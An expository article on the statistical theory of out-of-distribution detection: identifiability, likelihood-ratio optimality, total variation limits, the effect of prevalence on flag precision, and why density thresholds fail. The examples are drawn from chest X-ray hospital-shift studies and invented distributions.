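# When out-of-distribution detection is identifiable

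## What does it mean for a shift to be identifiable?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether a machine-learning model's inputs come from the same distribution as its training data. A model learns patterns that hold in its training data, so its answers on other kinds of input are not guaranteed to be right. Engineers therefore add a detector to catch such inputs, usually when nobody knows the right answers for them. The task is closely related to two others in statistics, anomaly detection, which looks for odd observations, and two-sample testing, which checks whether two sets of data share a distribution. Given enough data, a sensible method will solve some versions of the task, but no method can solve the others.

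Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to spot pneumonia on its own chest X-rays, then starts to receive scans from a second hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this situation with 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital ranked a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it 80% of the time on new Mount Sinai scans, but only 72% of the time on scans from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on NIH scans fell from 75% on new NIH scans to about 70% on Mount Sinai's.

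The same team trained another network to identify the hospital system from the scan alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans, so scans from these two hospitals could almost always be told apart. But the network was trained on scans from all three systems, while a hospital that wants to detect scans from elsewhere often has only its own to train on.

### The test mixture

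Call the distribution of the training inputs P, and let Q be a fixed, different distribution that produces the shifted inputs. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, treat detection as a hypothesis test and ask when the problem is identifiable. They describe the data at test time as a mixture, which for the inputs reads

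M = (1 − δ)P + δQ.

The prevalence δ is the share of test inputs that come from Q. If one in ten incoming scans is from the second hospital, then δ = 0.1. Each new scan arrives as if someone had chosen the second hospital with probability 0.1 or the first with probability 0.9, drawn a scan at random from that hospital, and kept no record of which one it was.

"Shifted" here describes where an input came from, not how unusual it looks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a distribution of cats. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an improbable draw from that distribution, while a dog comes from a different one. The review then treats the two cases alike because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same. The difference matters for identifiability, because a detector that flags whatever is rare under P will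 falsely flag the LaPerm and will miss any Q whose samples fall where samples from P are common.

The model also assumes that the training data contain nothing from Q. Ruff and colleagues warn that real training sets often violate this assumption, for instance when a machine has already begun to wear out by the time engineers record its "normal" behaviour.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if no two of its values produce the same distribution of observable data. Sample size plays no part in this definition, because the question is whether unlimited data would settle the value. Caron and colleagues use the word in a related but different sense, in which the problem is identifiable when a test's probability of detecting the shift tends to 1 as the number of test inputs grows. Under either definition, whether a shift is identifiable depends on what the observer can see and what the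 observer wants to know.

### Four questions under one name

The most common question is whether a single input is shifted. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, defines the task this way and notes that most work concentrates on semantic shift, meaning inputs from classes absent from the training data. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) formalises the question as a hypothesis test on a sample of size one. The null hypothesis is that the input x came from P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution. In practice, the test has to work on single inputs because a classifier must answer or abstain on each scan as it comes in.

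One can instead take a batch of m test inputs and ask whether their common distribution differs from P. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) study this in *Failing Loudly* as a two-sample test between training and test data, and say explicitly that such a test cannot decide whether an individual input is shifted. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also examines how small the batch can be.

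The answer can differ for single inputs and for batches. A hundred scans may each look ordinary for the first hospital, but if they all show women over eighty, the batch is clearly unusual. Conversely, one photograph of a cat among a thousand X-rays is easy to recognise but hardly changes any average over the batch. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) treats the two tasks separately and notes that single-input detection is poorly suited to detecting a shift in the distribution. For batches, it computes a score for every input and compares the whole distribution of scores with that of a reference batch.

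Caron and colleagues treat the two questions as one. They define the task as classifying each test entry, but their main theorem concerns a batch drawn entirely from Q, as the batch size grows without limit, so it applies to the batch question.

A third aim is to find the prevalence δ, which Dadalto and colleagues explicitly leave aside. Knowing that a batch is shifted is not enough to determine δ, because a few strongly shifted inputs and many mildly shifted ones can produce the same mixture.

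The last question is whether an algorithm can learn a good detector from training data alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes this as ordinary two-class learning with one class missing from the training set. For a single pair P and Q the question is trivial, because an algorithm could output the best detector for that pair without looking at any data. The question is nontrivial when one algorithm has to do well for every pair in a large set, which is how Fang, Li and colleagues pose it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

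### Measuring detection

A small invented example is enough to fix the basic measures. Suppose a program grades every scan as dark, medium or bright, with these frequencies:

| | Dark | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital (P) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Second hospital (Q) | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Suppose the detector flags every bright scan. Its false positive rate, written α, is the probability that it flags an input from P, here 5%. Its power, or true positive rate, is the probability that it flags an input from Q, here 85%. One sentence in Caron and colleagues mistakenly equates power with the false positive rate, but their own definition of power is the true positive rate. The same definitions apply to a batch test, with "batch" in place of "input".

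Both numbers depend on the detector's threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that the detector's score ranks a random input from P as more familiar than a random input from Q, with ties counting half. If dark counts as most familiar and bright as least, the scan from P ranks as more familiar with probability 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.8775. The two scans tie with probability 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1025. The AUC is therefore 0.8775 + 0.05125, or about 0.93, where guessing would give 0.5. The pneumonia percentages from Zech and colleagues are also AUCs, but for telling sick patients from healthy ones.

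The support of a distribution is the region where its samples can fall. In the example, all three grades have positive probability at both hospitals, so the supports are the same. The supports differ in the hospital data, where the NIH collection held only frontal X-rays and the other two also held side views. A side view has probability 0 under the NIH distribution, so a detector can flag it without raising a false alarm.

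The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for perfectly separable ones. In the example, the event "bright" gives 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, and no other event gives a larger difference. On real scans, the hospital-naming network labeled 99.95% of the NIH scans and at most 0.02% of the Mount Sinai scans as "NIH", so the total variation distance between the two is roughly 0.999 or more.

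### Why unlimited test data always reveal a shift

For any event A, the definition of the mixture gives

M(A) − P(A) = δ [Q(A) − P(A)].

If Q differs from P, they assign different probabilities to some event. The difference between M and P on that event is δ times the difference between Q and P, so M also differs from P if δ is above zero. The test mixture M therefore equals P only when δ = 0 or Q = P. Taking the largest difference over all events shows that the total variation distance between M and P is exactly δ times the distance between Q and P.

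An observer with unlimited test inputs and unlimited training data can estimate the frequency of any event under both M and P as precisely as desired. The observer does not need to know in advance which event to check, because for inputs made of finitely many numbers, a countable list of events (such as boxes with rational corners) is enough to tell any two distributions apart. The presence of a shift is therefore always identifiable, however rare the shifted inputs are and however much the supports overlap. The only assumption about Q is that it differs from P.

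With finite data, the size of the factor δ matters. If δ = 0.01 in the example, the share of bright scans rises from 5% to 5.8%. In 100 test scans, the expected number of bright ones is then 5.8, compared with 5 under P alone. The count has a standard deviation of about 2, so the difference would go unnoticed. In 10,000 scans, the expected numbers are 580 and 500 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the excess is easy to detect.

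The same dilution may appear in hospital data. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored patient data from seven Toronto hospitals without using outcomes. They found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a 14-day sliding window. Pooling a short disturbance with quieter months makes δ small. A fixed Q is also an idealisation, because the patients change from month to month during a pandemic.

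The bright-scan calculation assumed that the observer knew to count bright scans. When Q is unknown, the observer has to check many features at once, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Rabanser and colleagues compress images to 32 numbers and, in one version, test each number separately. To hold the overall false positive rate at 5%, they use a significance level of 0.05/32, or about 0.16%, for each test. A difference that would be significant in a single planned test can fail to reach this stricter level.

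Single inputs remain hard to classify even when everything else is known. Of the 580 bright scans expected among 10,000, 85 come from the second hospital and 495 from the first. A bright scan therefore has only about a 15% chance of being foreign, even though the test set almost certainly contains foreign scans. More test data would make that estimate more precise, but would not bring the chance closer to certainty.

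The population argument also applies only to what the observer records. Many monitors look at a compressed version of the input, and Rabanser and colleagues note that one can then construct shifts that change the inputs without changing the compressed data. They expect such cases to be very rare without an adversary. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers along directions that the final layer ignores, which left all 18 outputs unchanged to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A test on the representations detected all six alterations, but a test on the outputs detected none. More scans would not have helped the second test, because the shift is not identifiable from the outputs. The classifiers' errors did not change appreciably either, so missing the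 shift did no harm in this case.

### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

A change in the labels can make a classifier much less accurate without being detectable from the inputs. A classifier's data are pairs of an input X and a label Y, and their joint distribution is the distribution of X multiplied by the distribution of Y given X. If only the distribution of Y given X changes, the inputs have the same distribution before and after, so any rule that uses only inputs, however many, flags them equally often in both situations. Its power therefore equals its false positive rate. For example, suppose radiologists at the first hospital call a certain faint shadow pneumonia in 80% of cases and those at the second do so in 30%. A network that always answers "pneumonia" to that shadow drops from 80% to 30% accuracy on those cases, even though the distribution of scans is the same.

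This is known as concept shift, in contrast to covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) argues that concept shift explains much of the trouble with moving X-ray models between hospitals. The clearest evidence comes from NIH scans that other projects relabelled. The images are the same, so the inputs can't explain any disagreement. For pneumonia, the new labels matched the original ones with an F1 score of only 10%, where 100% would mean full agreement on which scans are positive. Part of that gap arises because a radiologist in one of the projects marked "lung opacity", which Cohen and colleagues also counted as pneumonia. A difference in what a label covers is a concept shift, and inspecting the scans would not reveal it.

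A change in how common the diseases are usually does show in the inputs. Pneumonia appeared on 1.2% of the NIH scans and 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai. If a visual feature were present on 60% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of the rest at both hospitals, it would appear on about 10.6% of NIH scans and 27.1% of Mount Sinai scans. A batch test could detect that difference without labels. New classes are likewise detectable only if their inputs are distributed differently from those of the old classes.

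Detecting a shift in the inputs does not show whether the shift matters. In the Toronto study, models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction, even though the distance between two distributions is the same both ways. Labels would make it possible to check directly, and Caron and colleagues note that in some settings, such as online learning, labels arrive with the inputs. Where labels are scarce, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the test inputs that look most foreign and checking the model's accuracy on those. This is a reasonable way to save labeling effort under a covariate shift, but under a pure concept shift no input looks more foreign than before, so the procedure has no basis for choosing which inputs to label.

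## How well can a single input be judged when both distributions are known?

Suppose an engineer knows P and Q exactly and has to decide whether one new input came from Q. Real engineers never know this much, but the best result in this case is a limit for every detector that looks at one input at a time, because nobody who knows less can do better.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio L(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how much more likely the input x is under Q than under P, where p and q are the densities of P and Q, or their probabilities if the inputs are discrete. In a 1933 lemma, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all detectors with a false positive rate of at most α, the one with the highest power flags x whenever L(x) > t, with t set so that the false positive rate is exactly α. If many inputs have a ratio of exactly t, the detector flags a random fraction of them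 to reach that rate.

In the invented example of graded scans, the ratio is 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07, for dark scans, 0.4 for medium ones and 17 for bright ones. At α = 5%, the best detector flags the bright scans and has 85% power. At α = 10%, it also flags a random fifth of the medium scans, which raises the power to 87%. Using the extra five percentage points on dark scans instead would raise it by only about 0.4 points.

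One can think of α as a budget. Flagging a region of inputs costs its probability under P and gains its probability under Q, so L is the gain per unit of cost, and the sensible way to spend the budget is to start with the highest L. The proof in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) makes this exact. Let R* be the region where L > t, and let R be any other region with P(R) ≤ P(R*). Whatever the two regions share adds equally to the power of both. In the part of R* outside R, q is greater than tp, and in the part of R outside R*, q is at most tp. Therefore

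Q(R*) − Q(R) ≥ t [P(R*) − P(R)] ≥ 0,

and R cannot have more power than R*.

Since the likelihood ratio gives the highest power at every false positive rate α, it also gives the highest AUC. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman et al., 2026) notes that it is also optimal when each type of error has its own loss. If a false alarm has loss c₁ and a miss has loss c₂, the detector that minimises c₁α + c₂(1 − power) flags x when L(x) > c₁/c₂.

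The likelihood ratio can be largest where p is highest, rather than at rare inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example in which P is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is a normal distribution with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation ε. Samples from Q cluster near 0, where p is highest. With ε = 0.1, a detector that flags the 5% of inputs with the lowest p has practically no power and an AUC of 0.06, far worse than guessing. The likelihood ratio is largest at 0, so the best detector flags the inputs closest to 0. Its power at α = 5% is 47% and its AUC is 0.94.

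Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this with images. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used the model's distribution as P, so they knew p exactly. Q was a set of celebrity photographs. Flagging images with low p gave an AUC of 0.96. They then briefly trained a second model on 40,000 images generated by the first, and its less accurate densities gave an AUC of 0.98. A less accurate p can do better because, by the lemma, the best score is p/q, and errors in p can happen to bring its ranking closer to that of p/q.

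The ratio also does not depend on the classifier the detector is meant to protect. Paplhám and colleagues compared it with regret, the amount by which a classifier's expected loss on an input exceeds the lowest achievable loss. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images, each labeled by about fifty people, once by how well the methods detected shifted images and once by how well they identified regret. The rank correlation was 0.18 when the shifted images resembled the training images and 0.04 when they did not. A detector that is good in the Neyman-Pearson sense therefore may not be good at finding the inputs on which the classifier could improve.

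If the two distributions are known only through samples, one can train a classifier to tell them apart. When the samples are equally large, the odds that an ideal classifier assigns to Q equal L(x), so the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was in effect estimating likelihood ratios. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this method to single pixels, with a substitute data set in place of the unknown Q. But estimating the ratio can be very hard. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, note that even for smooth ratios the worst-case error shrinks exponentially more slowly as the number of input dimensions grows.

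### The total variation limit

Let A be the region that a detector flags. Its power minus its false positive rate is Q(A) − P(A), and the total variation distance, TV for short, is by definition the largest value this difference can take. Hence

power ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

A detector that flags some inputs at random is an average of detectors with fixed regions, so the same limit applies to it. The detector that flags x whenever q(x) > p(x) reaches the limit. In the scan example, it flags only the bright scans, with 5% false alarms and 15% misses. These error rates add up to 1 − TV = 0.20, the smallest sum any detector can achieve.

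The inequality can also be used to estimate a lower bound on the distance, by subtracting any detector's false positive rate from its measured power. Caron and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tried to detect images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Their best detector caught 75.8% of the clothing with a false positive rate of 5.2%, so the distance between the two kinds of image is at least about 0.71. It is probably much larger, since the detector used only the classifier's output probabilities, not the images.

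TV also limits the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots power against α. The curve can never rise above α + TV or above 1, so the AUC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives this expression as the AUC of the best possible detector, but in general it is only an upper bound. For the scans, the bound is 0.98, while the best detector reaches 0.93. The best detector does reach the bound for two uniform distributions, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.8 to 1.8, because they have equal density where they overlap.

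### Overlapping supports

Zhang and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that if Q puts any probability on the support of P, every test has a positive probability of error. A perfect test would have to accept every input that P can produce, apart from a set of probability zero, but it would then also accept those inputs when they came from Q. A test with no false alarms therefore misses at least the share of Q that lies within P's support. For example, if P is the NIH collection, a test can flag side views, but Mount Sinai's frontal scans still have to be distinguished from NIH's.

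The proof assumes that P and Q have densities of the same kind and that "support" means the inputs where p is above zero. Without these assumptions, there are exceptions. Suppose a working sensor gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a broken one always reads exactly 0.5. The broken sensor's reading lies within the normal range, yet a test that flags only readings of exactly 0.5 is never wrong, because the working sensor has probability zero of giving that value.

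If the two distributions don't overlap, flagging every input where p(x) = 0 gives perfect detection. Zhang and colleagues think this is the case for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, since even infinitely many draws from CIFAR-10 should never yield a house number. They concede that nobody can test this assumption. Proposition 2 also doesn't give the size of the error. Two distributions can overlap everywhere and still be almost perfectly separable, so the total variation distance is much more useful than knowing whether they overlap.

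### Two normal distributions

Let P be N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be N(μ, 1) with μ above zero. Both can produce any real number, whatever μ is. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2),

which increases with x, so the best detector flags every x above some cutoff c. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) is below z. The false positive rate is then 1 − Φ(c) and the power is Φ(μ − c).

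The densities cross at c = μ/2. If every input above that point is flagged, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate equals the total variation distance, Φ(μ/2) − Φ(−μ/2) = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. The AUC is the probability that a draw from Q is larger than an independent draw from the other distribution. The difference between the two draws is normal with mean μ and variance 2, so the AUC is Φ(μ/√2).

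| μ | Total variation | AUC | Power at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 99% |

At μ = 1, a shift of one standard deviation, a detector with a 5% false positive rate misses three quarters of the shifted inputs. More training data or computing power would not change that, because the calculation already assumes that P and Q are known. Even when the AUC is 0.92, the detector misses more than a third of the shifted inputs at the same false positive rate.

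The total variation distance does not determine the power at low false positive rates. At μ = 1.35, the distance is 0.50 and the power at α = 1% is 16%. If Q instead draws from P half the time and otherwise produces inputs that P never does, the distance is still 0.50, but the power at α = 1% is 50.5%. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region* (2025) derives bounds on the achievable combinations of the two error rates from a broader family of distances, with the total variation limit as a special case.

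### How prevalence moves the threshold

The prevalence δ has no effect on the ROC curve or the AUC. Power depends only on Q, and the false positive rate depends only on P, so neither changes when shifted inputs become rarer. An engineer who only wants to hold α at 5% does not need to know δ.

To make as few mistakes as possible, the engineer does need it. Flagging x is a mistake if x came from P, which contributes (1 − δ)p(x) to the error, while leaving it alone contributes δq(x). The error-minimising rule is to flag x when

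δq(x) > (1 − δ)p(x), that is, when L(x) > (1 − δ)/δ.

The threshold on L is 1 when δ = 50%, 9 when δ = 10% and 99 when δ = 1%. Choosing the option less likely to be wrong for every x gives the smallest possible error. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* expresses this error as the integral of the smaller of (1 − δ)p(x) and δq(x), which equals (1 − TV)/2 when δ = 50%.

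If L(x) never exceeds (1 − δ)/δ, the best rule is to flag nothing, which gives an error of δ. This happens whenever δ is at most 1/(1 + Lmax), where Lmax is the largest value of L(x). For the graded scans Lmax is 17, so a hospital that wants the fewest mistakes should flag no scans, not even bright ones, when foreign scans make up less than 1/18 (about 5.6%) of the total. It should flag every scan when foreign scans make up more than 14/15 (about 93%).

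For the two normal distributions L has no maximum, so there are always some values worth flagging. The cutoff is

c = μ/2 + ln((1 − δ)/δ)/μ.

With δ = 1% and μ = 1, the cutoff is about 5.1, and the detector flags roughly one input in 2.6 million. With μ = 2, the cutoff is 3.3, and the detector catches about 10% of the shifted inputs but reduces the total error only from 1% to 0.95%. With μ = 4, the cutoff is 3.1, the detector catches 80% of the shifted inputs, and the error falls to 0.28%.

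The two kinds of mistake often shouldn't count equally. A missed scan from another hospital may do much more harm than an unnecessary check. If a false alarm does harm c₁ and a miss does harm c₂, the threshold on L becomes c₁(1 − δ)/(c₂δ). At δ = 1%, flagging bright scans is worthwhile if a miss does more than 99/17, or about 5.8, times as much harm as a false alarm.

### How many flags are correct?

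Among all inputs, the detector correctly flags a share of δ × power and wrongly flags a share of (1 − δ)α. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

δ × power / [δ × power + (1 − δ)α].

Take a detector with 95% power and a 5% false positive rate, and give it 10,000 inputs.

| Prevalence δ | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
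| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

A detector that flags 95% of out-of-distribution inputs and only 5% of in-distribution inputs would be excellent by the usual standards. Two normal distributions would have to be 3.29 standard deviations apart to allow it, and its AUC would be 0.99. But if only 1% of inputs were out-of-distribution, about five out of six flags would still be false alarms, because in-distribution inputs would outnumber the others 99 to 1.

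Raising the cutoff makes flags more likely to be correct, but more shifted inputs go undetected. In the same normal example, raising it from 1.645 to 3.29 reduces the false positive rate to 0.05% and the power to 50%. At δ = 1%, about 91% of the flags would then be correct.

The 16% is also an average over very different inputs. Zhang and Wischik give the probability that a particular input x came from Q as

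1 / [1 + (1 − δ)/(δL(x))].

At the original cutoff of 1.645, the ratio L is 1, so an input that barely triggers a flag has a 1% chance of being shifted, the same as an input picked at random. At x = 4, the chance is about 96%. This probability is more useful than the flag alone for deciding which flagged inputs to check first.

Experiments commonly use test sets in which half of the inputs are shifted, as Caron and colleagues did with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In such a mix, about 94% of their best detector's flags are correct. If only 1% of inputs were shifted and the error rates stayed the same, about 13% would be correct. The prevalence of shifted inputs can also change how the detectors rank. Their simplest detector, which flags images when the classifier's highest class probability is low, had the lowest AUC of the four (79.9%, against 85.3% for the best) and caught only 63.9% of the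 clothing images. But its false positive rate was 4.0%, compared with 5.2% for the best detector, so at 1% prevalence a slightly larger share of its flags, about 14%, would be correct.

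## What can be guaranteed when the shifted distribution is unknown?

The likelihood ratio test requires q, the density of the shifted inputs, which an engineer rarely knows. Suppose the engineer knows P exactly, so there is no estimation error, but knows nothing about Q except that it differs from P.

The sensor from the previous section gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1 while it works, and its reading never changes once it breaks. If the engineer knows that a broken sensor always reads 0.5, flagging readings of exactly 0.5 is a perfect test. But if the sensor can get stuck at any value between 0 and 1, a rule that flags 5% of normal readings accepts the other 95%, and it never flags a sensor stuck at one of the accepted values.

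The same argument works for any P. For any rule that flags 5% of P, Q could always produce a single input that the rule accepts, and the rule would then have no power. If P is continuous, it gives that input probability 0, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 1, and an engineer who knew this Q could detect it perfectly.

A Q that is spread over an interval can also go undetected. If P is N(0, 1) and the rule flags x when |x| > 1.96, the rule never flags samples from a Q that is uniform on [−0.01, 0.01], although Q's distance from P is 0.992.

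Randomising helps only a little. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) treats detection as a game in which the engineer chooses a probability r(x) of flagging each input x, and an opponent who knows r then chooses Q. The average of r(x) under P is the false positive rate α, so r(x) is at most α for some x, and the opponent can put all of Q there. So no rule can guarantee a power above α, and a useless detector that flags a random share α of inputs without looking at them already guarantees α.

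An averaging argument also shows this. If we divide N(0, 1) into 100 intervals of equal probability and let each possible Q be P restricted to one interval, then each Q is at distance 0.99 from P. But a rule's average power over all 100 distributions is exactly the probability that it flags an input from P, which is 5%. A rule that does better than 5% on some intervals must therefore do worse on others.

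### Proposition 1

The Q in the argument above depends on the threshold as well as the score, so a detector that misses it at one threshold may easily catch it at another. Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, for almost any score, there is a single Q on which the score fails at every threshold.

Let the score φ(x) be any function of a single input, possibly one that uses the exact density p. Suppose that, with positive probability under P, the distribution of x given φ(x) is not degenerate. Then there is a Q different from P for which the power equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the AUC is 0.5.

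"Not degenerate" means knowing the score leaves some doubt about the input. More precisely, each of these score values t has a set of inputs Aₜ whose probability given φ(x) = t is strictly between 0 and 1. Scores for images normally satisfy this condition because they reduce thousands of pixel values to one number.

The condition excludes scores that determine the input (except perhaps on a set of probability 0), such as φ(x) = x for a single sensor reading. Such a score loses no information, so whenever Q differs from P, some rule based on the score has power above its false positive rate. But the engineer would need to know something about Q to find that rule, and for any rule the engineer picks, there is some Q whose inputs it never flags.

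The proof moves probability between inputs that have the same score. Zhang and colleagues choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and, for each of the score values t above, define

q(x | t) = λp(x | t)/Cₜ if x is in Aₜ, and p(x | t)/Cₜ otherwise,

where Cₜ = λP(Aₜ | t) + 1 − P(Aₜ | t) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For all other score values, q(x | t) = p(x | t). To draw an input from Q, one draws a score t from its usual distribution under P and then draws x from q(x | t).

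Since Cₜ is greater than λ, the inputs in Aₜ are less likely under Q than under P, so the two distributions differ. But the score has the same distribution under both, so any rule that uses only the score flags inputs from P and Q equally often.

In the graded-scan example, 70% of scans under P are dark, 25% medium and 5% bright. Suppose the score records only whether a scan is bright, so that dark and medium scans share a score. Let A be the dark scans and λ = ½. Halving the weight of the dark scans gives dark and medium scans weights of 35 and 25. Scaling these up to total 95% gives a Q under which 55.4% of scans are dark, 39.6% medium and 5% bright. The detector flags 5% of scans under both P and Q.

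The Q in Proposition 1 is chosen to defeat a particular score and may not defeat others. For example, a score that separated dark from medium scans could partly detect the Q above. Combining several scores does not avoid the problem if different inputs still share all their scores, because the proof does not require φ to be a single number.

### Two shifts that leave the density unchanged

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a P that consists of two independent draws from N(0, 1), x₁ and x₂. The log-density is

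log p(x) = −log 2π − (x₁² + x₂²)/2,

which depends only on the distance from the origin. They construct two shifted distributions that preserve this distance:

- **Q** draws a point from P and flips the sign of x₂ if x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.
- **R** draws a point from P and moves it to (z, z) on the diagonal, where z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2.

For example, Q turns the point (1, −2) into (1, 2), and R turns it into (1.58, 1.58). All three points have a log-density of about −4.34. A detector that uses only the log-density has an AUC of 0.5 against both Q and R.

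Both would be much easier to detect if the shifted distribution were known. Q never produces points whose coordinates have opposite signs and is twice as dense as P elsewhere, so its distance from P is 0.5 and the best detector has an AUC of 0.75. R only produces points on the diagonal, where P has probability 0, so flagging points on the diagonal separates R from P perfectly.

The typicality test flags inputs whose log-density is far above or below the average over the training data. It also depends only on the log-density, so it cannot distinguish P from Q or R either.

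Zhang and colleagues argue that a claim about a detector's performance has to specify which shifted distributions it covers, not that shifts like these are common in practice. In security, though, a Q made of ordinary-looking inputs is quite plausible. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that an intruder can watch legitimate users and copy their most common behaviour.

### What does flagging low-density inputs assume?

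Many detectors flag x when p(x) is low. If q is constant, this is the same as flagging x when the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is high. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, conclude that a density threshold is optimal if Q is uniform on the support of P. They warn that it can perform arbitrarily poorly if Q is far from uniform and overlaps substantially with P.

Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods, including kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine, implicitly assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed. They interpret the uniform distribution as a default for someone with no information about the anomalies. This assumption requires a bounded input space, since no uniform distribution exists over the whole real line.

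A density threshold is optimal when the shifted distribution is uniform, but also whenever q(x)/p(x) falls as p(x) rises. The second hospital's scans are far from uniform, with 85% of them bright, but the likelihood ratio is highest for bright scans, which are the rarest under P, and lowest for dark scans, which are the most common. Flagging the rarest grade is therefore the right choice.

If the likelihood ratio orders the inputs differently from the density, the density threshold loses power. Let P be N(0, 1) and Q be N(1, 1). P's density is low in both tails, so a threshold with α = 5% flags x when |x| > 1.96. Its power is 17% and its AUC is 0.64, compared with 26% and 0.76 for the best detector, which flags only the upper tail.

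El-Yaniv and Nisenson give a different justification for density thresholds, based on the worst case. For a finite set of inputs, they prove that flagging the inputs that are rarest under P is the best deterministic strategy if the set of possible Qs meets two conditions. First, if the set contains a Q that gives more probability to a common input than to a rarer one, it must also contain a Q that favours the rarer one by at least as large a margin and leaves the probabilities of all other inputs unchanged. Second, if two inputs are equally common under P, swapping their probabilities in any Q in the set must give another Q in the set.

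These conditions can fail. In one example, three inputs have probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85% under P, and 1%, 2% and 97% under the only possible Q. With α at most 10%, a deterministic rule can flag either the first input or the second, but not both. Flagging the first, which is the rarest under P, catches 1% of Q, while flagging the second catches 2%.

A rule that is optimal in the worst case may also guarantee very little. The set of all distributions satisfies both conditions, but no deterministic rule can guarantee power above zero against it.

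### Changing the coordinates

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the units. Brightness values spread evenly between 1 and 100 are not spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh argue that this undermines density thresholds even when the engineer knows p exactly. If an invertible function f changes the coordinates, the density becomes

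p_new(f(x)) = p(x)/|J(x)|,

where J(x), the Jacobian determinant of f, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. The inputs contain the same information as before, but their ranking by density may change.

Changing coordinates can provably change a probability density almost arbitrarily. Let p be a strictly positive density on a convex space, and let s be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. Then there are coordinates in which the density at each input x equals s(x). In one dimension, a function f with slope p(x)/s(x) gives these coordinates.

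Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates does not solve the problem, because Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Even knowing that a network's internal representation follows a standard Gaussian distribution does not determine which inputs have low density.

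*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) examines the problem in particle physics, where researchers look for signs of new particles among ordinary collisions. In the paper's simplest example, P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(1, 1). Replacing x with Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, makes P uniform between 0 and 1. All inputs then have the same density under P, so a detector cannot use low density to flag any of them.

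Replacing x with tanh(x + 2) is worse because it makes inputs that should look suspicious look especially normal. In the original coordinates, the input x = 2 has about one seventh the density of the input x = 0. In the new coordinates, it has about seven times the density of that same input.

Kasieczka and colleagues also trained detectors on a two-dimensional version. An autoencoder, which flags inputs that it reconstructs badly after compressing them, and a normalizing flow, which estimates p, both worked reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after the first change of coordinates and did worse than guessing after the second. A classifier trained to separate a sample from P from a mixture containing 10% shifted inputs did equally well in all three coordinate systems. The classifier estimates a ratio of two densities, and a change of coordinates scales both by the same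 factor, so |J(x)| cancels.

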